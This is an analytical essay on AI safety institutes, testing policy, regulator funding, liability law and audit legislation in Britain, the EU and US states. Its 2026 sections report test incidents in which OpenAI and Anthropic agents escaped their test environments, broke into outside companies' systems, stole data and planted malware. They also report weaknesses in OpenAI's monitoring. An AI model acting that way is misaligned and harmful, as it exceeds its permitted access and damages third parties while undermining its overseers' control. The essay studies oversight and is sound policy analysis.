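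This would not stop the thief, and it would need a regulator for each type of application. For the model itself, AI Now thought the regulation of systemic risk in finance might be a better guide than drug approval. Bank supervisors watch a bank continuously, rather than certifying it for one purpose, because its failure could damage institutions that never dealt with it. A government that supervised AI developers this way would need staff who can test models, so AI Now's alternative would still leave a good deal of work for a body like the British institute.

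Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that private firms assess AI for use in critical infrastructure. The institute would help set the requirements for these assessments, and Britain's national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them. They acknowledged that this would need a wider mandate. The scheme would be closer to type certification than anything the institute does now, because each assessment would concern a particular use. But if the company under assessment chose and paid its assessor, the scheme would have the same weakness that AI Now found in audits.

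## 2023 to 2026: did testing displace work on liability, markets and AI in use?

Regulators who assessed each use of AI, as AI Now proposed, would need money, staff, research and in many cases new laws. Critics claim that the institutes took money and attention that would otherwise have gone to this work. But without an institute, a government might have spent the money on computer chips, or not spent it at all. The best evidence of what ministers would have done is the timing of their decisions, the reasons officials gave for them, and the choices of other governments.

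### Money for regulators

On 6 February 2024 the British government promised £10 million to help regulators deal with AI. Its press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, also mentioned the £100 million invested in the AI Safety Institute. Ministers had decided that existing regulators would handle AI in sectors such as healthcare, finance and education, so the £10 million was the main new money for the bodies meant to oversee AI in use.

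In a ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament, a website that carries parliamentary records, the department said it was still designing a way to distribute the fund. It hoped to launch the fund that summer and allocate the money over two financial years. In May the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum "clearly insufficient", according to Wired-Gov, which carries official announcements. Wiggin, a law firm, reported the committee's calculation that if 14 regulators shared the money equally, each would get about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain. The committee suggested a levy on industry. But the MPs endorsed the policy of leaving each sector to its own regulator, as Tech Monitor noted.

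In September 2025 UK ministers announced £2.7 million for regulators' AI skills, intended to "streamline the regulatory environment" and bring new technology to market faster (UK government, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*). Ofgem, the energy regulator, would develop an AI tool to speed up approvals for clean energy. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which several regulators work together, received £800,000 for an online library to help innovators comply with the rules (DRCF, 2025). The Office for Nuclear Regulation received £261,028 to study AI in nuclear installations (ONR, 2025). The nuclear project concerned safe use, but most of the rest would help companies get products approved or help regulators use AI themselves.

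| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66m in 2025–26, then a planned £60m a year to 2029–30 | Testing and research on advanced AI |
| Regulators, promised February 2024 | £10m over two financial years | Skills and tools for dealing with AI |
| Regulators, announced September 2025 | £2.7m | AI skills, largely to speed up approvals |
| AI assurance, announced September 2025 | £11m | New tools for checking AI systems |
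| Equality and Human Rights Commission | £17.1m a year | All its work, including discrimination by AI |

The institute's figures come from DSIT (2025), the department that runs it, and exclude the £120 million that ministers promised in October 2026. In 2025–26 the institute received about 13 times the yearly average of the regulators' £10 million fund. It is unclear whether that fund included the £2.7 million.

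The gap is large, but regulators were short of money before the institute existed. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that the Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had been frozen since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described as equivalent to a 35% cut. Ministers imposed that freeze 11 years before the Bletchley summit, so they cannot have done it to pay for testing models. Regulators told the same parliamentary committee that the Equality Act already covers most discrimination by AI, but they lacked staff and money, so they mostly reacted to cases after the harm.

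The institute's money also came from a budget that regulators would have been unlikely to draw on. DSIT lists the institute in its research and development plans, which total £58.5 billion over the four years from 2026–27. The institute's £240 million is about 0.4% of that. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described the same £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. The plan also pays for a twentyfold expansion of public computing power and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. If ministers had closed the institute, the money would probably have gone to computing power or support for British AI firms.

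The evidence that testing took money from regulators is therefore weak. The desire for growth explains more of what happened to the regulators. In January 2026 the technology secretary wrote to 19 of them, asking each to publish a plan for enabling AI innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her letters influenced their priorities more than anything the institute did.

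It is also uncertain whether more money for oversight would have reduced harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute's May 2026 report, *Measuring Up*, found little evidence on whether AI governance measures achieve their aims. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, summarised the institute's complaint that governments count the organisations that have adopted a framework without checking whether anyone is better off. Critics who want to move money from testing to assurance have to address this lack of evidence, because assurance may have limits as serious as those of model tests.

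### Research on AI in use

The claim that testing displaced research on AI in use is more plausible, because the institute's budget could have paid for such research. The February 2024 announcement included £2 million for projects on responsible AI in areas such as education and policing, compared with £100 million for the institute. But it also included £19 million for 21 projects on trustworthy AI, and nearly £90 million for nine research hubs and a partnership with the United States on responsible AI, so Britain was also funding work other than testing.

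Two studies have measured how much attention researchers and developers give to the neglected subjects. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. Companies concentrated on testing and alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends). Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

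They then searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words associated with risky uses or behaviour, such as "hospital", "hiring", "misinformation" and "sycophancy". When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got a share of the credit. On that count, 67 corporate papers, or 4% of the companies' output, dealt with these subjects, compared with 217, or 6%, from the universities. Companies produced nine papers on medical settings, and universities produced 53. Only 22 papers from either group dealt with behavioural risks such as persuasion, and none examined addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

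Universities gave these subjects only a slightly larger share of their attention than companies did, even though they do not sell chatbots, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. They think it spread from companies to universities. Lack of data, which they document well, is another likely cause. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, while outsiders have to rely on press reports of incidents and a few released sets of conversations.

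The percentages are rough because they depend on which words appear in a paper's abstract. A study of parents using a medical app would not count if its abstract lacked the chosen words. Any paper with "financial" in its abstract would count, whatever its subject. Only 18% of the papers on finance and 26% of those on medicine were also classed as safety research, so many of them probably had nothing to do with harm.

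Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at what developers and outsiders publish about particular models. They chose seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance between groups of people
- environmental cost
- privacy
- financial cost
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

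They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report scored 0 if it left the subject out, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, and 3 if it explained its results in enough detail to interpret them. They examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

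Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers built their sample. They found outside papers by searching for evaluations of the seven subjects, so those papers had something to report, while a developer that skipped a subject scored zero. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not how good the evaluation was. Still, only about 8% of developers' reports said anything about the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders could rarely supply this information because only the companies know whom they hired.

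Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said their company played down its work on bias because of the political climate. Another said companies avoided reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad. None of the explanations quoted in the paper involves government testers.

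The dates also make it hard to blame the institutes. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later, before any institute existed. The score for bias fell from 0.94 at the start of 2024 to 0.23 by that summer, as a critic would expect, but was back up to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, while the institutes were still testing models. Each quarter's average over this period covers between 4 and 22 models, so one or two detailed reports can change it a lot.

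Together the studies are good evidence that developers neglect social effects and that research on AI in use is thin, but almost no evidence that the institutes caused either problem. Strauss and colleagues included no government institute in their sample. Reuel and colleagues read the reports of joint tests with UK AISI and METR but left them out because the tests covered subjects outside the study's scope, such as biosecurity.

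That exclusion supports a narrower criticism. The published joint tests covered dangers that developers were already testing for, but none of the seven subjects that developers neglected. A government also has more bargaining power than a university and could use it to ask for records of how people use AI products, but the British institute has used most of its bargaining power to get early access to models.

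### The institutes' own work on society

UK AISI funds some research outside model testing. In April 2025 it announced 20 grants for work on "systemic safety", which concerns the people, services and institutions that AI affects as well as the models. The grants were worth up to £200,000 each, so the round cost at most £4 million, about 6% of the institute's annual budget. According to the UK government, a separate £5 million Challenge Fund was for security research, including work on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems.

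The institute's researchers have also studied ordinary users. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, they surveyed about 2,000 people in Britain and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year. They also saw a surge of negative posts on an online forum for users of AI companions when a companion service broke down. This is deployment-context research on the risk for which Strauss and colleagues found no papers. A survey can show how common such use is, but the institute would need usage records or a long study of the same people to learn whether it harms them.

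The renaming in February 2025 made this work less secure. Kore and Dhawan reported that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" on its public pages and removed references to AI causing "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare". "Resilience" suggests protecting society from attackers or sudden shocks, which does not easily cover a product that works as its maker intended but is unfair to some of its users. The new wording evidently did not stop all such research, since the survey came out ten months after the change.

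Other governments gave their institutes a different mix of work. Singapore has done the most on finished applications, through the pilot that paired companies with specialist testers. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator also organised a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, formerly of the British institute. People from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes about their own cultures in several models.

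In September 2024, Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating whole systems built on language models. It covers fairness, privacy and the explainability of answers as well as security and misuse. Setting out what companies should examine takes fewer resources than examining their systems for them, and the guide is not evidence of how many companies followed it.

India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other research bodies. It grew out of a government programme that was already funding projects on bias, privacy and ways to audit algorithms. The institute's problem is a lack of money. The budget for India's national AI programme, approved in 2024, allocated about 0.2% to safe and trusted AI and more than 40% to computing power.

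These examples show that a government can found an institute without copying Britain's choice of subjects. Singapore both tests models and studies their social effects, which weakens the claim that testing necessarily drives out such study. In India, as in Britain, computing power took much more of the money available for AI than safety testing did.

### Competition authorities

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did more about AI after the institutes opened, which is evidence against the claim that testing displaced work on market structure. It opened a review of foundation models on 4 May 2023, ten days after ministers launched the Taskforce, and published its first report in September. In April 2024 it warned of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

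The authority also looked at individual deals, including Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic. It closed these cases without intervening, mostly because it concluded that the deals did not legally qualify as mergers it could investigate. In October 2025 it used new powers to designate Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority impose rules on the company. The designation covers the AI-generated answers in Google's search results but not its Gemini chatbot.

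In January 2024, while the US Commerce Department was still setting up its AI safety institute, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships.

None of this broke up a company or made chips cheaper, and AI Now could fairly call it too little. But nobody has produced evidence that testing was the reason. The best-documented pressure on the British authority came from the government's growth policy. In January 2025, after asking regulators to do more for economic growth, ministers replaced its chair with Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business. The House of Lords committee warned about capture but did not say that the institute was taking up the authority's time. On markets, then, the evidence goes against the claim that testing displaced other work.

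### The European liability directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. People harmed by an AI system would still have had to show that a company was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. This would have helped a family suing the maker of the medical app, because they cannot see how the model arrived at its advice.

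On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its work programme for the year, saying it foresaw no agreement. The European Parliament and national governments had mostly set the proposal aside while they negotiated the AI Act. By the time they returned to it, the EU had revised its law on defective products to cover software, including AI, and some lawmakers thought this made the directive unnecessary.

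Axel Voss, the German member who led the Parliament's work on the directive, called the withdrawal a mistake and blamed lobbying by the technology industry. The announcement came on the day JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked European regulation at the Paris summit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure was the cause and said the EU wanted to cut red tape to encourage investment.

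No AI safety institute plays a part in any of these accounts. The European AI Office could not use its power to evaluate models until 18 months later, so the Commission had no test results to offer in place of a right to sue. The AI Act did take up legislative time that might have gone to the directive. But the act is a binding law with fines, of the kind the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted, and it would be odd for critics of voluntary testing to count this as testing displacing work on liability. A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. Lawmakers who have required companies to check a product before sale may feel less need to help the people it injures, though that would be an effect of regulation in general.

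The remedies that critics want can also conflict. Strauss and colleagues want companies to share records from products in use with outside researchers. Because such records could expose companies to lawsuits, they propose safe harbours for those who share. Reuel and colleagues recommend similar protection for developers who report in good faith. Such protection might help research on AI in use but weaken liability, unless a legislature protected the act of reporting and left victims free to sue over the harm.

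### The British AI bill

The record on legislative time is the most favourable to the critics. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that when Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in October 2023, he said only governments could properly assess risks to national security. In the same speech he said Britain would not rush to regulate, asked how anyone could write sensible laws about something they did not yet fully understand, and said the government was instead building the ability to evaluate models. He was presenting testing as something Britain would do before legislating and, for the moment, instead of legislating.

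His ministers repeated the argument. Late in 2023 Donelan told the House of Commons committee that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament. She said that a law would take about a year and that the government had acted on safety first. In February 2024 the government wrote that it "will not rush to legislate", but for the first time it described binding rules it might later impose on developers of the most advanced models. Some of the people who had done most to promote testing also wanted a law. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose staff had helped write the 2023 paper on dangerous-capability tests, both welcomed the prospect of binding rules.

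The government had decided against an early law before the institute existed, though. Its white paper of March 2023, published before the Taskforce existed, asked regulators to apply a set of principles without giving them new legal duties. Testing gave ministers a better answer to people who wanted a law, but the decision did not depend on it.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In January 2025 it told the Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and that it would "shortly" publish a consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The Guardian later reported two reasons for the bill's delay, neither of which was about the institute. In February 2025 it reported that ministers wanted to stay in step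 with the Trump administration, and in June that they were planning a broader bill, which would also deal with copyright and would take at least another year.

Ministers began to mention the institute when MPs asked about regulation. In November 2025, when asked what the government was doing to regulate AI, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that existing regulators already covered most systems at the point of use and that the institute's work supported this approach, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 he listed three things the government was doing to make sure companies developed AI responsibly, with the institute first and regulation at the point of use last, as Westminster Brief recorded. The order of a list in a spoken answer is weak evidence, but these answers fit the suspicion, which Kore and Dhawan reported, that institutes could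 help governments put off stricter rules.

After he left office, Sunak openly gave voluntary testing as a reason to do without a law. *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, a Bloomberg column (Olson, 2025), quotes him as saying at a conference in November 2025, "The right thing to do here is not to regulate." His reason was that companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the researchers in London who tested their models. This is the clearest case of someone who had held power over AI policy making that argument.

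It is still weaker than it sounds. Sunak could no longer pass or block a bill, and a month earlier he had become an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, though he said he would give his pay to charity. More importantly, he had already concluded in 2023 that the government should not regulate, because it knew too little. Two years later, his reason was that companies were cooperating with the people who had learned more. Since he kept his conclusion when his reason changed, he would probably have opposed a law even without an institute.

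In August 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Narayan, a serving minister, came closer to making legislation depend on the voluntary arrangement. He told Reuters that the government would look at regulation to force testing before release if circumstances changed. He said Britain already had early access to frontier models, which he called "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*, and he did not want to obsess over "the mechanism". His remarks implied that the government saw no urgent need to compel companies that were already handing over their models. The interruption that autumn showed the risk of relying on voluntary access.

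This is moderate evidence that successful voluntary testing made a British law less urgent. But that law was mainly about frontier models. It would have put the institute on a statutory footing and imposed duties on the companies it tests. Nobody in government had proposed that the bill include new rights to compensation, money for research on AI in use or limits on the power of cloud companies. If voluntary testing helped to delay the bill, it mainly delayed compulsory testing, which many of the institute's own supporters wanted.

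South Korea founded an AI safety institute and legislated at about the same time. The institute opened in November 2024, and the following month the National Assembly passed a general law on AI, with duties for companies whose systems affect people's health, jobs or loans. This makes it hard to argue that Britain's institute left Parliament no time for a law, though one case cannot prove that Britain would have passed one with a different prime minister or a less cautious view of Washington.

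## 2026: outside testing enters law, and the question of liability

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its hacking tests had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside companies during tests months earlier. These incidents raised the question of who was checking the companies' tests, after three years of argument about whether governments should test models. American states were by then writing outside audits into law, and their legislators had to decide how much an audit should help a company that is later sued.

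### What OpenAI let investigators see

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argued that the public knew of the break-ins only because the companies chose to report them, and that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or could have required anyone to disclose them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for outside verification of AI, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Their argument is a little too strong for OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face's own security staff had noticed suspicious activity. It fits Anthropic's case better, because nobody noticed at the time that its models had stolen data from one company and planted malware in another.

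OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. The investigators said they covered 26 June to 13 July, which is more than a week but leaves out most of the two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period in less depth.

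The investigators relied partly on AI models to analyse the agents' behaviour, and Wijk said the models were "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations. Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* added that the investigators struggled to get the full dataset and could not question the model involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already proposed that companies log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

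Over the same weeks, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to try out a broader arrangement. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that it let outsiders read OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. In November, OpenAI made a third arrangement, signing agreements with four outside groups, including Apollo Research.

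| | Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system | Apollo Research's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | July and August 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Four months, agreed in November 2026 |
| Outside researchers | Three, on site for six days in total | Two, accompanied on site and using OpenAI's devices | Six |
| What the public gets | A 91-page report | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports |
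| Redactions | Researchers noted any that mattered to their conclusions | OpenAI could redact, and researchers could not reveal where | OpenAI may ask for them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The November terms are better than the pilot's because they let Apollo explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo still cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In all three cases the company decided which outsiders to let in and what they could examine.

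### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company for a long period with access similar to its employees'. In September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of frontier models, Anthropic promised to admit them. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

The newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the writer who publishes as thezvi, compared this promise with the November agreements. It praised OpenAI's choice of groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and noted that nobody had forced the company to admit them. But it argued that the agreements did not give the groups the access an employee has, because OpenAI gives each group what OpenAI thinks the group needs for its assessment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the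 White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

Donald Trump had announced that accord with technology executives on 29 September. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls that keep their models working as intended, and to have independent auditors assess them. Trump called the accord "tremendous self-regulation". In *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters*, Adjei pointed out that it is voluntary, sets out no consequences for a company that breaks it, and lets each company appoint its own auditors and have its own board review their findings.

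A company that picks its own examiner can avoid the strictest one. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos asked how the embedded evaluators would be chosen and whether an industry-controlled body should make decisions that affect everyone. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, also warned that private auditing invites conflicts of interest, so this worry is not confined to critics on the left.

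Financial Express's *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* proposed a way to settle disputes over publication. The company could correct errors and identify information that would help an attacker, but an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to leave out. The public would see the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction, and a note of any serious disagreement. This would remove most of the company's control over the findings, but it could not help an evaluator the company had never given access.

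### Audit laws in Illinois and California

The Illinois legislature went further than the accord in May 2026 by passing SB 315, which the governor indicated he would sign. The bill requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have complied with the law. According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary, reports any significant departures from the requirements, assesses the company's internal controls, and discloses conflicts of interest. The attorney general can read the full report, and the company must publish a summary.

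OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The bill has the weakness AI Now saw in audits in 2023, because the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed procedures, and the company writes the most important ones itself. A developer that set itself modest limits and kept to them could still get a good report. But the audit is compulsory, and a public official with enforcement powers sees the result, neither of which is true of the White House accord.

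California's legislators had repeatedly tried to require audits and failed. The early text of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. It also removed an audit requirement from a 2025 law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Trade associations objected that there were no agreed standards or professional rules for auditors, and called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

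On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that address this objection. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 covers "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which are auditors the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. By the start of 2028, the Government Operations Agency must decide what an IVO has to show to qualify and when the state can revoke that status. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to build or sell AI in California.

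The legislature also removed much of what might have pleased the critics. The June draft would have created a state commission with a seat for civil society and another for workers. The commission's stricter standards would have required auditors to consider how people were likely to use or misuse a system, which groups it would affect, and whether someone should monitor it after release. The final law has no commission and does not list these criteria. It requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the agency consults consumer and labour groups "as appropriate". The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The objection was reasonable, but the final law guarantees companies a place in the process and no longer guarantees one to the public's representatives.

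### Trading a test for protection from lawsuits

SB 813 was originally much more generous to developers. Under the March 2025 draft, the attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence against a lawsuit, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

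The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis of that draft, gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover money from the company or the software's developer. With the medical-advice app, the parents of an injured child would have lost their claim even if the maker had known for months that the app overlooked that symptom.

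Supporters of the draft, including a group of academics, wanted companies to accept outside checks without a law that fixed technical rules in advance. Because the scheme was voluntary, it needed to offer companies a reward, and protection from lawsuits was an attractive one. The committee answered that this protection would defeat the purpose of the checks. It said a certified developer would have little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers, and a company using the product would be better off not looking at all, because its findings could be used to show that it had caused harm on purpose. It also said certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, added that courts could already take a company's compliance with good safety standards into account.

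Developers do not seem to have been behind this proposal. TechNet, a technology trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the draft, although it would have protected many of their members. They objected to its vague criteria and to how little say industry would have in the certifying bodies. The draft's sponsor, Fathom, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers. The record therefore most clearly shows the interest of a prospective tester, an interest that critics of the institutes have rarely discussed.

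| Version of SB 813 | Effect of the outside check in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Draft of March 2025 | A complete defence for any defendant, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Courts presume that the developer took proper care, unless the injured person produces evidence against it |
| Draft of June 2026 | No stated benefit. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable |
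| Law signed in September 2026 | The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" |

Under the final law, passing an outside check does not by itself reduce a company's liability. If the family sues a developer, the developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The clause covers any completed audit, whatever the result, so the family could presumably rely on a bad one. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts were already doing. SB 813 therefore gives companies little reason to seek an audit, since audits are voluntary and provide no automatic protection from liability. Freedman and Hadfield hope that insurers will eventually supply the missing incentive, because an insurer cannot price the risk of a catastrophe without an assessment it trusts.

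In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies in a voluntary partnership with the federal government get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. In August it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. Neither proposal would have stopped an injured family from suing for ordinary negligence, but a company could have satisfied a state's binding requirements by joining a voluntary testing arrangement. This is the clearest case of a developer asking for testing to replace other law.

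Members of Congress have since proposed compulsory checks. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would write CAISI into law and have it license IVOs, which would examine each large frontier developer twice a year. CAISI could refer problems to the attorney general. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the draft lists no protection from lawsuits. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Freedman and Hadfield supported in August, licensed IVOs would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk "within acceptable bounds". That is harder than what Illinois requires its auditors to judge, and someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create independent oversight and a way to shut down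 dangerous models.

Testing can also make a company easier to sue. Ritchie noted that if the British institute warns a developer about a new risk, the warning could later support a claim that the developer was negligent. A company with good legal advice might therefore avoid a voluntary test that it expected to fail. A safe harbour would remove that fear by making it harder for injured people to sue, while a law requiring the test would prevent the company from avoiding it.

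### The critics in September

AI Now's Heidy Khlaaf responded to the summer's events in *Nature* on 22 September, arguing that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves and that AI should face the independent oversight and meaningful penalties that apply to aviation and banking. According to the AI Now Institute, her colleague Boyan Milanov responded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 30 September, arguing that predictions of AI catastrophe have no basis in scientific work and that companies' calls for regulation are attempts to set their own standards. Kayser-Bril (2026) had made a similar argument in April in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He contrasted the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who delayed regulation by raising doubts about known harms, with AI companies, which he thought delay it by talking constantly about possible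 future harms.

Some of the companies' proposals fit Milanov's second claim. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, September 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted to address the risks through rapidly changing industry practices, with government oversight. Ramos described Demis Hassabis's plans for a public-private body to set standards, and expected it to give companies too much influence. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (L.A. Times, 2026) reported that Altman asked for a "lighter touch" and said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits.

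Amodei's proposals of June 2026 fit the criticism much less well. He called for compulsory third-party testing of the largest models and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed, which a company that wanted only to write its own rules would be unlikely to propose. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer and be largely free to publish their concerns. In 2024 it had expected that testing might eventually become a legal requirement, but thought that industry, government and academics should experiment first.

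Even so, Amodei named only four subjects for the tests: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research in ways that worsen the other three. A model could pass all these tests and still give dangerous medical advice or discriminate against job applicants.

The July break-ins, in which agents got into other organisations' computers, make it hard to dismiss all of these dangers as unscientific, but they are far from evidence that AI will cause human extinction. Khlaaf attributed the break-ins to AI companies often ignoring safety and security practices that other industries established long ago. On that view, they were ordinary engineering failures, which inspectors with ordinary powers could have helped to prevent. Someone more worried about loss of control would see them as early signs of a new kind of danger. Both would probably agree that inspection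 is needed but disagree about whether good engineering would be enough.

In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, wrote that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let such cases go past the first stage. She asked the authorities to act immediately over the Hugging Face attack. The law professor Zephyr Teachout complained in the L.A. Times that people were treating OpenAI's claim that it had not intended the harm as settling the matter. The first draft of California's SB 813 would have given that excuse legal force for any certified system that injured someone.

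### The fear that testing makes the danger look managed

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe have a separate objection to evaluations. They think that frequent tests, published results and agreements with evaluators give politicians the impression that someone has the danger under control. An evaluation can prevent harm only if someone must act on a bad result, and in most places no law requires that. These critics also object that developers can carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. They think a company that might endanger everyone should have to prove that its work is safe before it continues.

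Companies' retreat from their promises supports this objection. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported in July on an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached specified levels of danger. A test that would once have triggered a pause may now lead only to a published result. Several reviewers were well-known advocates of strong action on AI, so they were not neutral, but companies' published policies are easy to compare over time.

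AI Now also puts the burden of proof on companies, though it would disagree with people who fear extinction from AI about almost everything else, including which harms matter. Both object that testing without a rule attached lets a company continue by default.

Defenders of evaluations answer that a legislature can more easily make an existing voluntary practice compulsory than create the practice and the duty at once. The California trade associations' letter partly supports this, because the lack of qualified auditors was one of their main arguments against compulsory audits. But legislators can also create an auditing profession without requiring audits, as SB 813 shows.

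### Whether critics got what they asked for

After the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and others asked for compulsory independent testing. Khan also called for it in 2026, along with breaking up the largest AI companies and "truly independent supervision". A defender of outside testing can fairly argue that Illinois has met part of this demand, and that critics should not reject a law merely because OpenAI and Anthropic support it.

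This reply is strongest against critics who objected to voluntary terms. It works less well against AI Now, which argued against audits but made an exception for regulators enforcing a legal standard. An Illinois auditor is instead a private contractor hired by the developer. The bill also concerns catastrophic risks, so it would not address most of the harm that the 2023 signatories described.

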